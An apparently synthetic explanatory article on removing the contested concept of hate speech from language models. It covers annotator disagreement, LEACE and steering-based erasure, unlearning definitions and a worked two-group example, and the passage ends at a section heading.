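# Removing a contested concept from a language model: the case of hate speech

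## How a concept is found in a language model and removed from it

A language model is a program that learns to continue text by training on a very large collection of writing, much of it from the web. The collection contains insults, threats and contempt for whole groups of people, and the model can produce all of these. Researchers have tried to remove such material from models by training them to prefer other answers, by filtering the collection before training, and by finding and changing the numbers inside a trained model that go with hateful text. The last approach is called concept erasure, where a "concept" is any property that a text can have or lack, such as being in French or being hateful.

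All of these methods start from a set of texts labeled as having the property and a set labeled as lacking it, and then work on whatever separates the two sets. This causes little trouble for French, because almost everybody labels the texts the same way. But groups of readers, countries and legal systems differ on which statements are hate speech. A method can therefore succeed completely by its own measure and still remove things that many people would not call hate speech, or leave in place things that they would.

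### Hate speech, toxicity and offensive language

Hate speech is, roughly, speech that attacks people because of a protected characteristic such as race, religion or disability. Toxicity is a broader label for rude, disrespectful or abusive language, whether or not it targets a protected group, and it overlaps heavily with offensive language. The guidelines behind *CrowdCounter* (2024), a dataset of replies to abusive posts, make the usual distinction between hateful and offensive speech. They define hate speech as speech that expresses hatred of a person or group, or aims to humiliate or insult the group's members, because of an attribute such as religion or gender. Offensive speech insults its target with profanity or rude wording and need not involve such an attribute. Swearing at another motorist is toxic and offensive, but not hateful under this definition. The review *Towards generalisable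 hate speech detection* (2021) also distinguishes hate speech from personal attacks, which need not concern the victim's identity, and from cyberbullying, which requires repetition over time against someone unable to fight back.

The choice between these labels greatly affects how many texts a researcher works with. *A Unified Deep Learning Architecture for Abuse Detection* (2018) describes a widely used collection of about 25,000 tweets, of which crowd workers labelled 77% as offensive and 6% as hateful. A researcher who sets out to remove what is "offensive" in that collection therefore works with about thirteen times as many tweets as one who sets out to remove what is "hateful".

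Even hate speech alone can be defined in several ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hate Speech* takes from the legal scholar Robert Post four bases for a definition: the harm it causes, the ideas it conveys, the kind of words it uses, and its attack on people's dignity. The same sentence can count as hate speech on one basis and not on another. A slogan demanding that an ethnic group leave France, with no slur in it, is not hate speech if the definition depends on the type of word. It is hate speech if the definition depends on content, and a politely worded sentence to the same effect probably is too. On a definition by harm, the polite version counts only if it is likely to create a hostile or intimidating environment, which depends on the surroundings as much as on the sentence. A definition by type of word also wrongly includes reclaimed slurs, which members of the targeted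 group use in a non-hostile sense.

### Contested concepts and vague ones

Vagueness explains only part of this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* explains that a term is vague to the extent that it has borderline cases, which further inquiry cannot settle. A man 1.8 metres in height is neither clearly tall nor clearly not tall, and measuring him again does not help. Hate speech has borderline cases too, but people also disagree about cases that each of them finds perfectly clear.

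*Essentially Contested Concepts* (Gallie, 1956) gives the classic account of contested concepts. Gallie had in mind concepts such as art, democracy and the Christian tradition, whose use "inevitably involves endless disputes about their proper uses". He thought that good arguments and evidence could sustain such disputes without resolving them. He compared them to an imaginary championship with no points or judges, where the title goes to whichever team plays best. One team bowls for speed, another for accuracy, and each team's supporters sincerely call their own side the true champions. Gallie listed four conditions for such a concept. People must use it to credit a valued achievement; the achievement must be internally complex; people must be able to rank its parts in different orders without absurdity; and the concept must be open to revision as circumstances change. He completed the definition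 with a fifth condition, that each party knows others contest its use of the concept and has some grasp of their criteria.

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, writing about the rule of law, distinguishes contested concepts from vague ones by where the uncertainty or disagreement lies. It is uncertain whether some colours between blue and green count as blue, but these are cases at the edge of the concept. People disagree about even the central cases of democracy. Some consider the United States a paradigm of it, while others consider it a poor example because it lacks proportional representation or does too little for its worst-off members.

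Hate speech fits most of Gallie's conditions but plainly fails the first, because people use the term to condemn, not to credit an achievement. One could widen the condition to cover any evaluative term, and many writers have used "essentially contested" even more loosely, but this would depart from Gallie's own condition. Gallie himself raised the objection that the teams in his example might simply be playing different games under one name. He answered that they all acknowledge a common exemplar, an earlier team or tradition whose play they weigh differently. Something similar may hold for hate speech, since hardly anyone who uses the term would exclude a call for genocide. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, however, the philosopher Alexander Brown holds that the term is systematically ambiguous, with a family of meanings but no single underlying one.

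The weaker notion is enough for removing concepts. From here on, a contested concept is one whose proper application is disputed by people who all understand the word. A merely vague concept doesn't qualify, though a concept can be both, and Gallie himself calls his concepts "persistently vague" in a footnote. When people label texts for a concept that is only vague, they disagree mostly about the middling cases, and asking more people gives a steadier estimate of where the middle lies. If the concept is contested, they also disagree about texts that each of them finds easy to label, and the average of their labels may match a definition that none of them holds.

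### From the word to the test

*Position: Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (2025) adapts a scheme from the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier for turning an abstract idea into data. It begins with a background concept, the broad cluster of meanings that people attach to a word. Somebody narrows this to a systematized concept, usually a written definition. A measurement instrument (guidelines, annotators, classifiers, rules for combining scores) then applies the definition to produce measurements. Every step involves a choice, including the three that removing a concept from a model adds: finding a direction inside the model that is associated with the labels, editing the model, and testing whether the edit worked.

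The first is the written definition, which is often missing. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025) surveyed 135 hate speech datasets and found that 17% report no definition, 53% adopt an earlier one and 30% state their own. Among the definitions, 60% specify the basis of the hatred, such as an identity or group membership, and only 36% mention intent. So for most of these datasets, the labellers decide whether a thoughtless remark with no hostile purpose counts as hate speech.

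Those people are the annotators, who read each text and mark whether it contains the concept. (Some studies now use a model as annotator.) Researchers decide whom to recruit, what to tell them, and what to do when they disagree. They usually combine the annotators' answers into one aggregated label per text, by majority vote or averaging, which discards the record of who disagreed. Researchers also choose the format of the labels. *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (2020) proposes replacing yes-or-no labels with a continuous scale from genocidal speech to supportive speech. It also notes that annotators typically agree less about hate speech than about simpler matters, such as whether a text is positive or negative. Some of the noise is plain inconsistency, which can be explained without a theory of contested concepts. *On Analyzing Annotation Consistency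 in Online Abusive Behavior Datasets* (2020) found a significant number of identical tweets with different labels within one popular dataset.

The guidelines, the annotators, the classifier (if there is one) and the threshold together make up a study's operational definition, the procedure that actually decides what counts as hate speech. It can differ from the written definition without anyone intending it. *xList-Hate* (2026) reviews evidence that automatic detectors rely too heavily on keywords and learn shortcuts that work on one dataset but fail on another. Such a detector's working definition is closer to "contains certain words" than to anything in the guidelines.

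### Activations, probes and directions

A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a long list of numbers for each token, often several thousand, called activations. Each list can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per number. Most concept erasure methods assume that texts with a given property tend to lie to one side of texts without it in this space.

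The simplest way to find that side is to subtract averages. Run the model on the texts labelled hateful and on the texts labelled otherwise, record the activations $h$ at a chosen layer, average each pile, and take the difference:

$$s = \mathbb{E}[h \mid C=1] - \mathbb{E}[h \mid C=0]$$

Here $C$ is 1 for texts with the label and 0 for the rest. The result $s$ is a concept direction, and the method is called difference in means. For example, suppose an activation has only two entries, and the average is (3, 1) for the hateful texts and (1, 1) for the others. Then $s$ is (2, 0), since the averages differ only in the first entry.

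The direction depends as much on the comparison texts as on the hateful ones. If a researcher compares hateful posts with encyclopedia articles, the direction will also reflect slang, profanity and bad spelling, since these also distinguish the two sets. The direction can also change with the layer and token position the researcher chooses.

A probe tests whether a text's label can be predicted from the model's activations. It is a simple classifier, usually a linear one, which multiplies each entry of the activation by a weight, adds the results and classifies the text as hateful if the sum passes a threshold. Researchers train it on some texts and test it on others. A good score shows that activations and labels are correlated, but not that the model uses this information when it writes or that the labels capture hatred rather than, for example, the presence of certain group names.

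### What LEACE guarantees

If a probe can read the label, one can ask for an edit after which no linear probe can. The best-known solution is LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, which Belrose and colleagues introduced in *LEACE* (2023). Write $X$ for the activations and $Z$ for the labels. The activations linearly guard $Z$ if no linear predictor of $Z$ does better than a constant guess, one that ignores the text altogether. (Better, here, means a lower average loss, for any loss function that is convex in the prediction.) The central theorem is that this holds exactly when

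$$\mathrm{Cov}(X, Z) = 0,$$

that is, when no entry of the activations rises or falls with the label on average.

For a yes-or-no label, the covariance between the label and the activations equals the share of texts with the label multiplied by the gap between their mean activation and the overall mean. The covariance is therefore zero exactly when texts with the label and texts without it have the same mean activation. Because the loss is convex, any linear predictor's average loss is at least what it would be if every activation were replaced by the mean of its group. If the two means are equal, the predictor would then receive the same input for every text and could do no better than a constant guess. If the means differ, a linear predictor trained with the standard cross-entropy loss can beat the constant guess.

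Many edits bring the covariance to zero. Replacing every activation with zeros does it, and wrecks the model. LEACE picks, among all affine edits (multiply by a matrix, add a constant), the one that changes the activations least in mean squared distance. For a yes-or-no label, and provided the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the activations has an inverse, the formula reduces to

$$r(x) = x - s\,\frac{s^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}{s^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}s},$$

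where $\mu$ is the mean activation over all texts and $s$ is the difference in means from before. Every activation slides along the concept direction, by an amount that depends on how far it lies from the average once one has allowed for correlations between the entries. In the toy example, with piles of equal size and uncorrelated entries, a text at (2.5, 4) moves to (2, 4): its first entry goes to the common average and its second stays put. To cover a whole network, the same paper applies the edit at each layer in turn.

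In the LEACE theorem, $Z$ is a column of ones and zeros recording the labels, and the proof does not depend on where they came from. The word "perfect" in the paper's subtitle is therefore accurate for whatever labels are supplied, even random ones. If the labels record the majority vote of a few crowd workers, LEACE removes the linear trace of that vote. If another group would have assigned different labels, those labels have their own covariance with the activations, and a probe may still recover them after the edit. Belrose and colleagues tested the method on part of speech, which people rarely dispute, and on gender bias.

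*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists three limits of the guarantee, which apply even to the supplied labels. The guarantee holds on the data used to fit the edit, but not automatically on new texts. A nonlinear classifier may still recover the label. And a label that can no longer be read across the whole collection may still be readable within parts of it. The paper shows this last limit on chest X-rays, where chest tubes tend to occur with a diagnosis of collapsed lung. After LEACE had erased chest-tube status, a classifier could still detect it among patients with the same diagnosis. The same could happen with posts if, for instance, annotators apply the hateful label more often to posts about religion. An auditor who pools all posts might fail to detect the label, even though it remains readable among the posts about religion. The paper also points out that LEACE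 forces a linear probe trained on the fitting data to score at chance, so reporting that score as a success adds no evidence.

### Steering as a form of erasure

Steering came out of practice more than theory. While the model runs, one adds a multiple of the concept direction to the activations, $h + \alpha s$, to get more of the concept, or subtracts it to get less. In erasure mode the amount to subtract is exactly as much of the direction as the activation contains:

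$$f(h) = h - \langle h, s\rangle s,$$

with $s$ scaled to length one and $\langle h, s\rangle$ measuring how far $h$ extends along it.

Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026), in *MidSteer*, proved that this rule is a special case of LEACE. The two coincide when the activations are standardised, meaning that they have mean zero, equal variance in every direction and no correlations. Setting $\mu$ to zero and $\Sigma$ to the identity matrix in the LEACE formula above gives the steering rule. Real activations are not standardised. The steering rule still gives both piles the same mean, and so achieves linear guardedness, but it moves the activations more than necessary. In the toy example it sends (2.5, 4) to (0, 4), a move of 2.5, whereas LEACE moves the point by only 0.5. The extra movement can damage abilities unrelated to the concept.

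The result means that steering and LEACE depend on labels in the same way, because both derive the concept from the two piles. Testing whether the concept has been removed can introduce another definition of it. When Gaintseva and colleagues steered a model from toxicity toward helpfulness, they measured the remaining toxicity with Detoxify, a classifier trained on a separate set of labels. The method doesn't ensure that the definition used to find the direction matches the one used to measure what remains.

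### Preference training and data filtering

Models decline to write hateful content mostly because of training on preferences. Annotators, or a model standing in for them, compare two answers to the same request, and the developer adjusts the model's weights to make the preferred kind of answer more likely and the other kind less likely. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains directly on these pairs, while negative preference optimization (NPO) uses only examples of what to avoid. The working definition of hate speech is then spread across thousands of comparisons, which makes it harder to inspect than a written rule. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position: The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs*, class such methods as suppression or refusal. The model becomes less likely to produce certain outputs under certain prompts, and they cite work in which paraphrases, other languages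 or a little further training brought back supposedly forgotten content.

Filtering takes place before training. The developer runs a classifier or a word list over the collection, drops every document that scores above a threshold, and trains the model on the rest. Changing the definition of hate speech then means training again, which is expensive. Filtering also removes more than hostile speech, because a document that quotes abuse in order to condemn it may well score high. A model with little exposure to abuse may also be worse at recognising it. Experiments on filtering provide evidence on both points.

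### Deleting data and removing a concept

Researchers often file all these methods under "unlearning", and two papers of 2026 object. The word first belonged to a problem about privacy. Someone asks a company to delete their records, but a model has already trained on them, and the company would like a model that behaves as if it never had. Write $D$ for the training data, $S$ for the records to forget and $\mathcal{A}$ for the training procedure. The ideal result is $\mathcal{A}(D \setminus S)$, a model trained from scratch on everything else. That is usually too expensive, so an unlearning method $\mathcal{U}$ tries to reach a similar model by a shorter route. As training involves chance, the standard definition compares probabilities. For every set $R$ of possible models,

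$$\Pr[\mathcal{U} \in R] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\mathcal{A}(D \setminus S) \in R] + \delta,$$

and the same with the two sides exchanged, where small values of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ mean that the two are hard to tell apart.

In *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) propose calling this untraining and keeping "unlearning" for removing a behaviour or concept of which $S$ holds only some examples. In their example, a model trained on a collection of shapes has to forget two circles and a star. After perfect untraining, it still handles the two circles correctly because it learned about circles from all the others, but it fails on the star because few other stars remain. Similarly, perfectly untraining a thousand hateful posts out of millions would leave a model almost unchanged if it had memorised none of them, and it could still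 write new hateful posts as well as before.

Yoon and colleagues make nearly the same distinction but swap the names. They would reserve "machine unlearning" for the deletion of specified data and call everything else by other names, such as suppression, editing or alignment. In their view, a demand that a model forget harmful behaviour depends on a policy that someone has to set. For example, someone must decide whether forgetting how to make bombs covers only step-by-step instructions or also a good deal of ordinary chemistry. They also show that confusing unlearning with these other aims makes tests misleading. A model that refuses every question on a topic scores perfectly on a benchmark that counts missing answers, although a model retrained without the data might still answer some of those questions reasonably.

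When $S$ is a list of records, anyone with the data and enough computing power can build the reference model, retrained without those records, and compare. For a concept, Triantafillou and colleagues sketch a similar reference, a model retrained without the complete set of examples of that concept, but they concede that specifying the set may be impossible in practice. Their concern is mostly that the examples are too many and too varied to find. With a contested concept, even people who had read every document in the collection would disagree about which ones belong in the set. A team that counts any insult based on religion would exclude different documents from a team that requires intent to incite. The two teams would therefore train different reference models, and a method could match one exactly while still being far from the other.

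## Removing a concept that two groups of annotators define differently

Annotators who disagree about hate speech may differ only in how strict they are. Suppose they all rank a set of posts in the same order from mild to vicious, but some call only the most vicious tenth hateful and others the most vicious half. Their labels differ on 40% of the posts. But if the model's activations shift along a straight line as the posts get worse, a concept direction fitted to the strict labels will be roughly parallel to one fitted to the lenient labels, so erasing one mostly erases the other.

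Removal is harder when annotators respond to different features. One annotator might object to a politely worded claim that some ethnic group is inferior but not to swearing, while another objects only to the swearing. Their labels give different directions, and a researcher has to decide what to remove. So it matters which kind of disagreement real annotators have.

### Who finds which posts offensive

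In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) ran two online studies in the United States, asking people how offensive and how racist they found various posts. They deliberately defined neither word. In one study, 641 people rated the same 15 posts. Five contained swearing aimed at nobody, five were harmless posts in African American English (a family of dialects common among Black Americans), and five expressed prejudice against Black people without swearing. The participants were 85% white and 13% Black, and 59% liberal and 29% conservative. They also answered questionnaires about their attitudes, including a scale of racist beliefs that measures denial of racial inequality and resentment of minorities.

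The table gives the main correlations between an annotator's attitudes and average rating. A dash means that the study found no significant association.

| Annotator's attitude | Anti-Black posts, rated racist | African American English, rated racist | Swearing, rated offensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | −0.57 | 0.09 | – |
| Conservative politics | −0.44 | 0.08 (borderline) | 0.17 |
| Traditionalism | −0.24 | – | 0.25 |
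| Belief that hate speech does harm | 0.53 | – | – |
| Belief that offensive speech should be free | −0.47 | – | – |

A correlation of −0.57 is large for this kind of research, and means that scores on the racist beliefs scale account for about a third of the variation in how racist participants found the anti-Black posts. Participants' race mattered less. Black participants rated the posts slightly more offensive than white participants did (3.85 against 3.59 out of 5), but the two groups didn't differ significantly in how racist they found the posts.

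Strictness alone cannot explain the row for conservative politics, because conservative annotators rated anti-Black posts lower than liberals did and swearing higher. The evidence on African American English is much weaker, since the correlation of 0.09 explains less than 1% of the variation and rests on five posts. In the other study, Sap and colleagues had 173 people rate 571 posts, with each post rated by two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black annotators. In a model that allowed for each person's general tendency to rate high or low, conservatives again rated posts in African American English as more racist (a coefficient of 0.21). The gap was larger (0.47) for posts in the dialect that contained a particular slur that Black speakers have widely reclaimed.

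Neither study shows how people would label under detailed guidelines, which might narrow the differences. But it seems fairly clear that American annotators who rely on their own understanding of the words differ in what they object to as well as in how easily they object.

### The Measuring Hate Speech corpus

The best-known dataset for studying such differences is the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, the source of the continuous scale from supportive to genocidal speech. *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* describes how the comments were gathered from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit in 2019. Because hateful comments are rare, the team used classifiers to oversample comments that were likely to be hateful or to mention an identity group. They then paid 11,143 American workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to label 50,070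 comments. Each worker received 26 comments, six of them from a shared reference set, and answered ten questions about each one. The first nine covered matters such as disrespect, dehumanization and violence, and the tenth was directly about hate speech.

A statistical model turns the answers into one score per comment. For comment $n$, question $i$, annotator $j$ and answer level $k$, it assumes

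$$\log\frac{p_{nijk}}{p_{nij(k-1)}} = \theta_n - \delta_i - \alpha_j - \tau_k .$$

The left side is the log odds that the annotator picks level $k$ over the level just below. These odds rise with the comment's hatefulness $\theta_n$ and fall with the question's difficulty $\delta_i$ (few comments count as genocidal), the annotator's severity $\alpha_j$, and the answer's rarity $\tau_k$. Confusingly, an annotator with high "severity" is less likely to call a comment hateful.

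Each annotator gets a single $\alpha_j$, so the model corrects only for strictness. Someone who is quick to see hatred of one group and slow to see hatred of another may get an average severity. *The Measuring Hate Speech Corpus* (Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) also reports dropping annotators with extreme severity and those whose answers were more erratic, or more uniform, than the model predicted. This is a sensible protection against careless workers, but it may also have removed some careful ones who understood hate speech in an unusual way. The screening left 8,472 annotators and 39,565 comments. According to Hugging Face's *Dataset card for Measuring Hate Speech*, the public release has 135,556 rows, which is between three and four annotators per comment on average. More than 80% of the annotators identified as white.

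Ostrowicki and Plisiecki (2026), in *Semantic Gradients Interactions in SSD*, used this corpus to test whether an annotator's race changes which meanings attract a high score. They took 44,813 annotation records for comments about people of colour, roughly three quarters of them from white annotators. They represented each comment by averaging its word vectors (lists of numbers that place words of similar meaning near each other) and compressing the result to 62 numbers, $x$. Then they fitted

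$$y = \alpha + \beta^{\top}x + \gamma m + \delta^{\top}(x\,m) + \varepsilon,$$

where $y$ is the hate speech score and $m$ records whether the annotator is white. The vector $\beta$ is the shared gradient, the direction in which a comment's meaning has to move for the score to go up. The vector $\delta$ is the interaction gradient, which shows how that direction tilts between the two groups.

The shared gradient ran from praise for artists of colour and thoughtful talk about race at the low end to slurs, calls for extermination and comparisons with vermin at the high end. The interaction gradient was statistically significant but small, explaining 1.9% of the variation remaining after the shared gradient and the main effect of race. At its two ends, white annotators were more sensitive to words for violence, images of disease and explicit talk about racism, while annotators of colour were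 more sensitive to emotional commentary on race and quarrels in Spanish within Latino communities.

Of these themes, only the Spanish-language cluster reappeared when Ostrowicki and Plisiecki repeated the analysis with a different set of word vectors. The interaction was about the same size (1.7%), but academic and medical vocabulary now marked the white end, and cars, film premieres and consumer gadgets marked the other. Ostrowicki and Plisiecki therefore advise treating the themes as hypotheses.

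The outcome variable may also hide disagreement between the groups. In Hugging Face's *hatespeech 3-class column*, a discussion thread about the dataset, one of the corpus's creators explains that the hate speech score combines the answers of everyone who rated a comment into one number. If Ostrowicki and Plisiecki used that column as released, as their description suggests, then two annotators who disagreed completely about a comment still have the same $y$. An individual's judgment could affect the interaction only through its share in the pooled score, and the interaction could also reflect chance differences in which comments each group saw. The 1.9% figure would then be a poor measure of how far the groups' own judgments diverge.

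*Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory* (Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues, 2022), an earlier analysis of the corpus, avoids this problem by using each person's own answers. It estimated annotators' severity separately for comments targeting Black people and comments targeting white people, and compared the results for 4,276 annotators who had rated both. For the median Black annotator, the odds of giving a higher rating were 1.42 times as great when the target was Black as when the target was white, with the comment's estimated hatefulness held fixed. For the median white annotator, the ratio was 0.97, or almost no difference. Annotators within each group varied widely, and most showed no statistically significant difference between the two targets. The average difference is therefore real and moderate, but race poorly predicts whether any one annotator rates the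 two targets differently.

Group averages can also hide sharp conflict over particular texts. Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*, propose an "opposition index" for this,

$$2\cdot\min(P_{\text{low}},P_{\text{high}})\cdot(1-P_{\text{mid}}),$$

where the three terms are the shares of annotators who chose the low, high and middle ratings. It is 1 when annotators split evenly between the extremes, and 0 when nobody takes one of them. One of their examples comes from a dataset of offensive language. The comment criticises men who use degrading words for their girlfriends, and quotes the words. Three annotators called it inoffensive and two called it offensive, which gives an index of 0.8. On the hate speech corpus, their models' predictions of how much annotators would disagree about a text had a correlation of about 0.45 with the actual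 disagreement. The models did worse on texts with high opposition, and often underestimated it. A researcher who wants to handle disputed texts separately therefore can't yet rely on software to find them, and needs several annotators from each group.

### A constructed example

In an invented example, a model's activations have two entries. The first, $x_1$, is +1 if a text attacks a group and −1 if it doesn't. The second, $x_2$, is +1 if the text contains profanity and −1 if it doesn't. The two are independent, and each value is equally likely, so the four kinds of text are equally common. Annotators in group A label a text hateful when $x_1=+1$, and those in group B do so when $x_2=+1$, so the two groups agree on half the texts.

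| Text | Activation | A | B | Average erased | Majority erased (two A, one B) | Both labels erased |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack with profanity | (1, 1) | hateful | hateful | (0, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Polite attack | (1, −1) | hateful | not | (1, −1) | (0, −1) | (0, 0) |
| Profanity, no attack | (−1, 1) | not | hateful | (−1, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Neither | (−1, −1) | not | not | (0, 0) | (0, −1) | (0, 0) |

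Suppose a researcher gives each text the average of the two labels, which is 1, ½, ½ or 0 going down the table. Since $x_1$ averages zero, its covariance with this label is

$$\tfrac14\left(1\cdot 1+1\cdot\tfrac12-1\cdot\tfrac12-1\cdot 0\right)=\tfrac14,$$

and the same sum for $x_2$ also gives ¼. The direction to erase is therefore (1, 1). The entries have equal variance and no correlation, so LEACE, the minimal linear eraser, simply projects that direction away:

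$$r(x)=\left(\frac{x_1-x_2}{2},\ \frac{x_2-x_1}{2}\right).$$

The procedure works even though the averaged label is a number rather than a category, because the formula for the smallest edit in *LEACE* also covers numerical labels. Gaintseva and colleagues point out that, under squared error, no linear predictor beats a constant guess if and only if the covariance is zero. The edit makes the covariance zero, so by the standard test the researcher has erased the concept of hate speech.

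A linear probe can still recover much of what each group meant. The first entry of the edited activation is 1 for polite attacks, −1 for profanity without an attack, and 0 for everything else. A probe that predicts "hateful" at 1 and "not hateful" at −1 matches A's label in both cases. At 0, its predictions are no better than chance, so they are right half the time. Its overall accuracy is 75%, where chance is 50%. Reversing the probe's predictions gives the same accuracy for B's label.

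The first entry equals A's label minus B's, so it records only the groups' disagreement. Texts on which the groups agree have collapsed to a single point, so an attack containing profanity can't be distinguished from a recipe. The direction (1, 1) also matches neither group's definition of hate speech, because it weights attack and profanity equally and neither group thinks that both count.

The groups here disagree on half the texts, which is a lot. If the two features are correlated, so that the groups disagree on a share $d$ of texts with the disputes split evenly in both directions, the edit is the same and the probe's accuracy is $(1+d)/2$. If they disagree on one text in ten, the accuracy is 55%. An auditor might easily attribute that to noise, although the probe is still right about every disputed text.

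The rule for combining labels can matter surprisingly little. Suppose the researcher counts a text as hateful if either group objects, or only if both do. These are very different policies, covering three quarters of the texts in one case and one quarter in the other. But both labels have a covariance of ¼ with each entry, just like the average, and so LEACE makes the identical edit. A team could argue for weeks about whether to be cautious or permissive and end up with the same model. (This depends on the symmetry of the example. With real data the directions would differ, though perhaps not by much.)

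The number of annotators from each group matters much more. With two annotators from A and one from B, the majority vote is always A's label, so LEACE removes $x_1$ and leaves $x_2$ intact. A's concept can then be read only at chance accuracy, while B's can still be read with 100% accuracy.

Averaging the three votes instead doesn't help remove B's concept, even though it gives B's vote some influence. The direction to erase becomes (2, 1), and what survives is proportional to $x_1-2x_2$. This is negative when the text contains profanity and positive otherwise, so a probe still recovers B's label perfectly, while it recovers A's 75% of the time. In a noise-free example, any majority for A has this effect, because the texts on which the groups agree collapse to a single point only when the groups are exactly balanced. Noise in real activations would blur this result, but averaging over an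 unbalanced pool should still leave more of the smaller group's concept behind.

The remaining option is to stack the labels by giving LEACE one column for A and another for B and requiring zero covariance with both. In this example, the two directions span the whole space, so every text ends up at (0, 0). This removes both concepts completely, along with all information about profanity, which A considers harmless. In a model with thousands of entries per activation, stacking two labels removes at most two dimensions, so most information survives. But the model still loses its linear representation of something that one group never wanted to remove, and each additional group can add another such loss.

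### Choosing whose labels to erase

When annotators apply different definitions, the average of their labels depends on how many people the researcher recruited from each group. Majority voting depends on this mix even more. In a pool that is more than 80% white, such as that of the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, a view that only Black annotators hold will almost never win a majority.

One response is to give more weight to ratings from the people a comment is about. Goyal, Kivlichan and colleagues (2022) argue in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity* that raters who identify with the subject of a comment give more nuanced ratings than raters picked at random. The case for this approach is strong when understanding a comment depends on background, as with reclaimed slurs or coded insults. It is less clear what to do when a comment sets two groups against each other, or when members of the targeted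 group disagree among themselves, as the wide spread in the corpus suggests they often do.

Stacking removes every group's concept, so it gives each group a veto over what the model may represent. Sap and colleagues found that some annotators rated harmless posts in African American English as racist, and that annotators with stronger racist beliefs did so slightly more often. If such people form one of the stacked groups, the eraser will remove some of what distinguishes the dialect as part of the hate speech concept. In their study of annotator identity, Sachdeva and colleagues welcome sensitivity that protects marginalised groups and reject sensitivity that reinforces white supremacy. Their position seems reasonable, but adopting it means deciding whose labels count before computing the eraser, so stacking would not avoid the choice between groups, and that choice would need its own defence.

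The choice of what to erase is not arbitrary, because it can be based on how the model will be used. A platform that has promised to remove attacks on protected groups has a reason to erase group A's label and leave profanity alone. A service for schoolchildren may have reason to remove both the attacks and the profanity.

### Erasing within strata

A researcher may want to remove one concept while protecting another that overlaps with it. He et al. developed a method for this for use on medical images. They prove that ordinary erasure has a limit when the label to remove is associated with a task the user wants to keep. If the edit makes the label linearly unreadable over the whole collection but keeps a linear signal for the task, the label must remain linearly readable within at least one group of examples that share a task label.

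Their alternative, TC-LEACE, removes the differences within each stratum and leaves the association between task and label in place. It is LEACE with one column per stratum. Each column contains the label minus the stratum's average label for examples in that stratum, and zero for all others.

Suppose we change the constructed example so that the groups agree on three texts in four (a correlation of ½ between attack and profanity), and the researcher wants to remove B's concept and keep A's. Ordinary LEACE turns $(x_1,x_2)$ into $(x_1-\tfrac12x_2,\ 0)$, which has zero covariance with B's label. But among texts that A calls hateful, the first entry is ½ if there is profanity and 1½ if there isn't, so B's label can be read from it exactly. TC-LEACE instead gives $(x_1,\ \tfrac12x_1)$, so all texts that A calls hateful have one representation and all texts that A accepts have another. One can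 still guess B's label correctly for 75% of all texts, but only through A's label, which the researcher meant to keep.

Dialect may be a more useful stratum for hate speech. If annotators flag African American English too readily, their labels will correlate with the dialect, and ordinary erasure will remove some of the model's information about it. Erasing within each dialect would preserve most of that information, but it would also leave the annotators' bias in place, in the sense that dialect would still predict their labels.

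He and colleagues tested the method only on images. In their chest X-rays, the task to keep was diagnosing a collapsed lung, and the label to erase was the presence of a chest tube. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing. LEACE lowered a linear classifier's AUROC for the diagnosis from 0.907 to 0.731, while TC-LEACE lowered it only to 0.865. But TC-LEACE hid the tube no better than LEACE did. Within strata, the strongest attackers they tried detected it with an AUROC of 0.771 after LEACE and 0.767 after TC-LEACE, because neither method guards against nonlinear classifiers.

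On 85 pairs of attributes in photographs of faces, the advantage appeared mainly where the two attributes were strongly associated. Averaged over all pairs, it was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The method also needs enough examples in every combination of task and label. The X-ray data had only about 100 images showing a tube but no collapsed lung with which to fit one of the directions in a 768-dimensional space. The shortage would often be worse for hate speech, because the researcher needs both groups' labels for every text and few corpora have them.

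### Separate erasers on real data

No published experiment seems to have fitted separate erasers to different groups' hate speech labels and then checked how much of the other groups' concepts each eraser leaves. The closest work is *CASteer* (2025), on image generators. To suppress harmful pictures, it computes a steering direction for each of seven concepts, including hate, harassment and violence, and subtracts the average of the seven. It also offers a version that combines the separate directions without averaging them. Researchers therefore already have to choose between averaging directions and combining them separately, but for different harms rather than for different people's definitions of the same harm.

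The Measuring Hate Speech corpus could support such an experiment. It records each annotator's answers along with their race, politics and other characteristics. Most comments have too few annotators to compare groups text by text, but the team assigned comments to annotators largely at random, so one could estimate each group's direction from the comments its members rated. One would run the comments through a language model, fit erasers to each group's labels, to their average, and to the groups' labels stacked together, and then train probes for every group's label on comments held back from the fitting. One could use the reference comments, some of which more than 50 people rated, to see what happens to the disputed cases.

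The estimates would be less reliable for the smaller group. He and colleagues show that, when the label leaves a strong trace, the squared error that remains on new data after LEACE grows with the ratio of dimensions to examples. Of the records that Ostrowicki and Plisiecki analysed for comments about people of colour, 32,900 came from white annotators and 8,861 from annotators of colour. If the records were independent, the remaining error would be nearly four times as large for the annotators of colour, even if the researcher gave both groups' labels equal standing.

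## Predicting each annotator's judgment instead of the majority's

People in a group such as "conservatives" or "Black annotators" often disagree with one another. To avoid averaging over their differences, a researcher can keep each annotator's labels separate and train a model to predict each person's judgment. This is part of a wider approach called perspectivism, which treats disagreement among annotators as information rather than error. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) surveys more than 110 works on the subject. The older methods it describes assume that each text has one hidden true label and estimate how reliably each annotator reports it. They therefore treat someone who consistently applies an unusual definition of hate speech as unreliable.

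### Soft labels, heads, embeddings and juries

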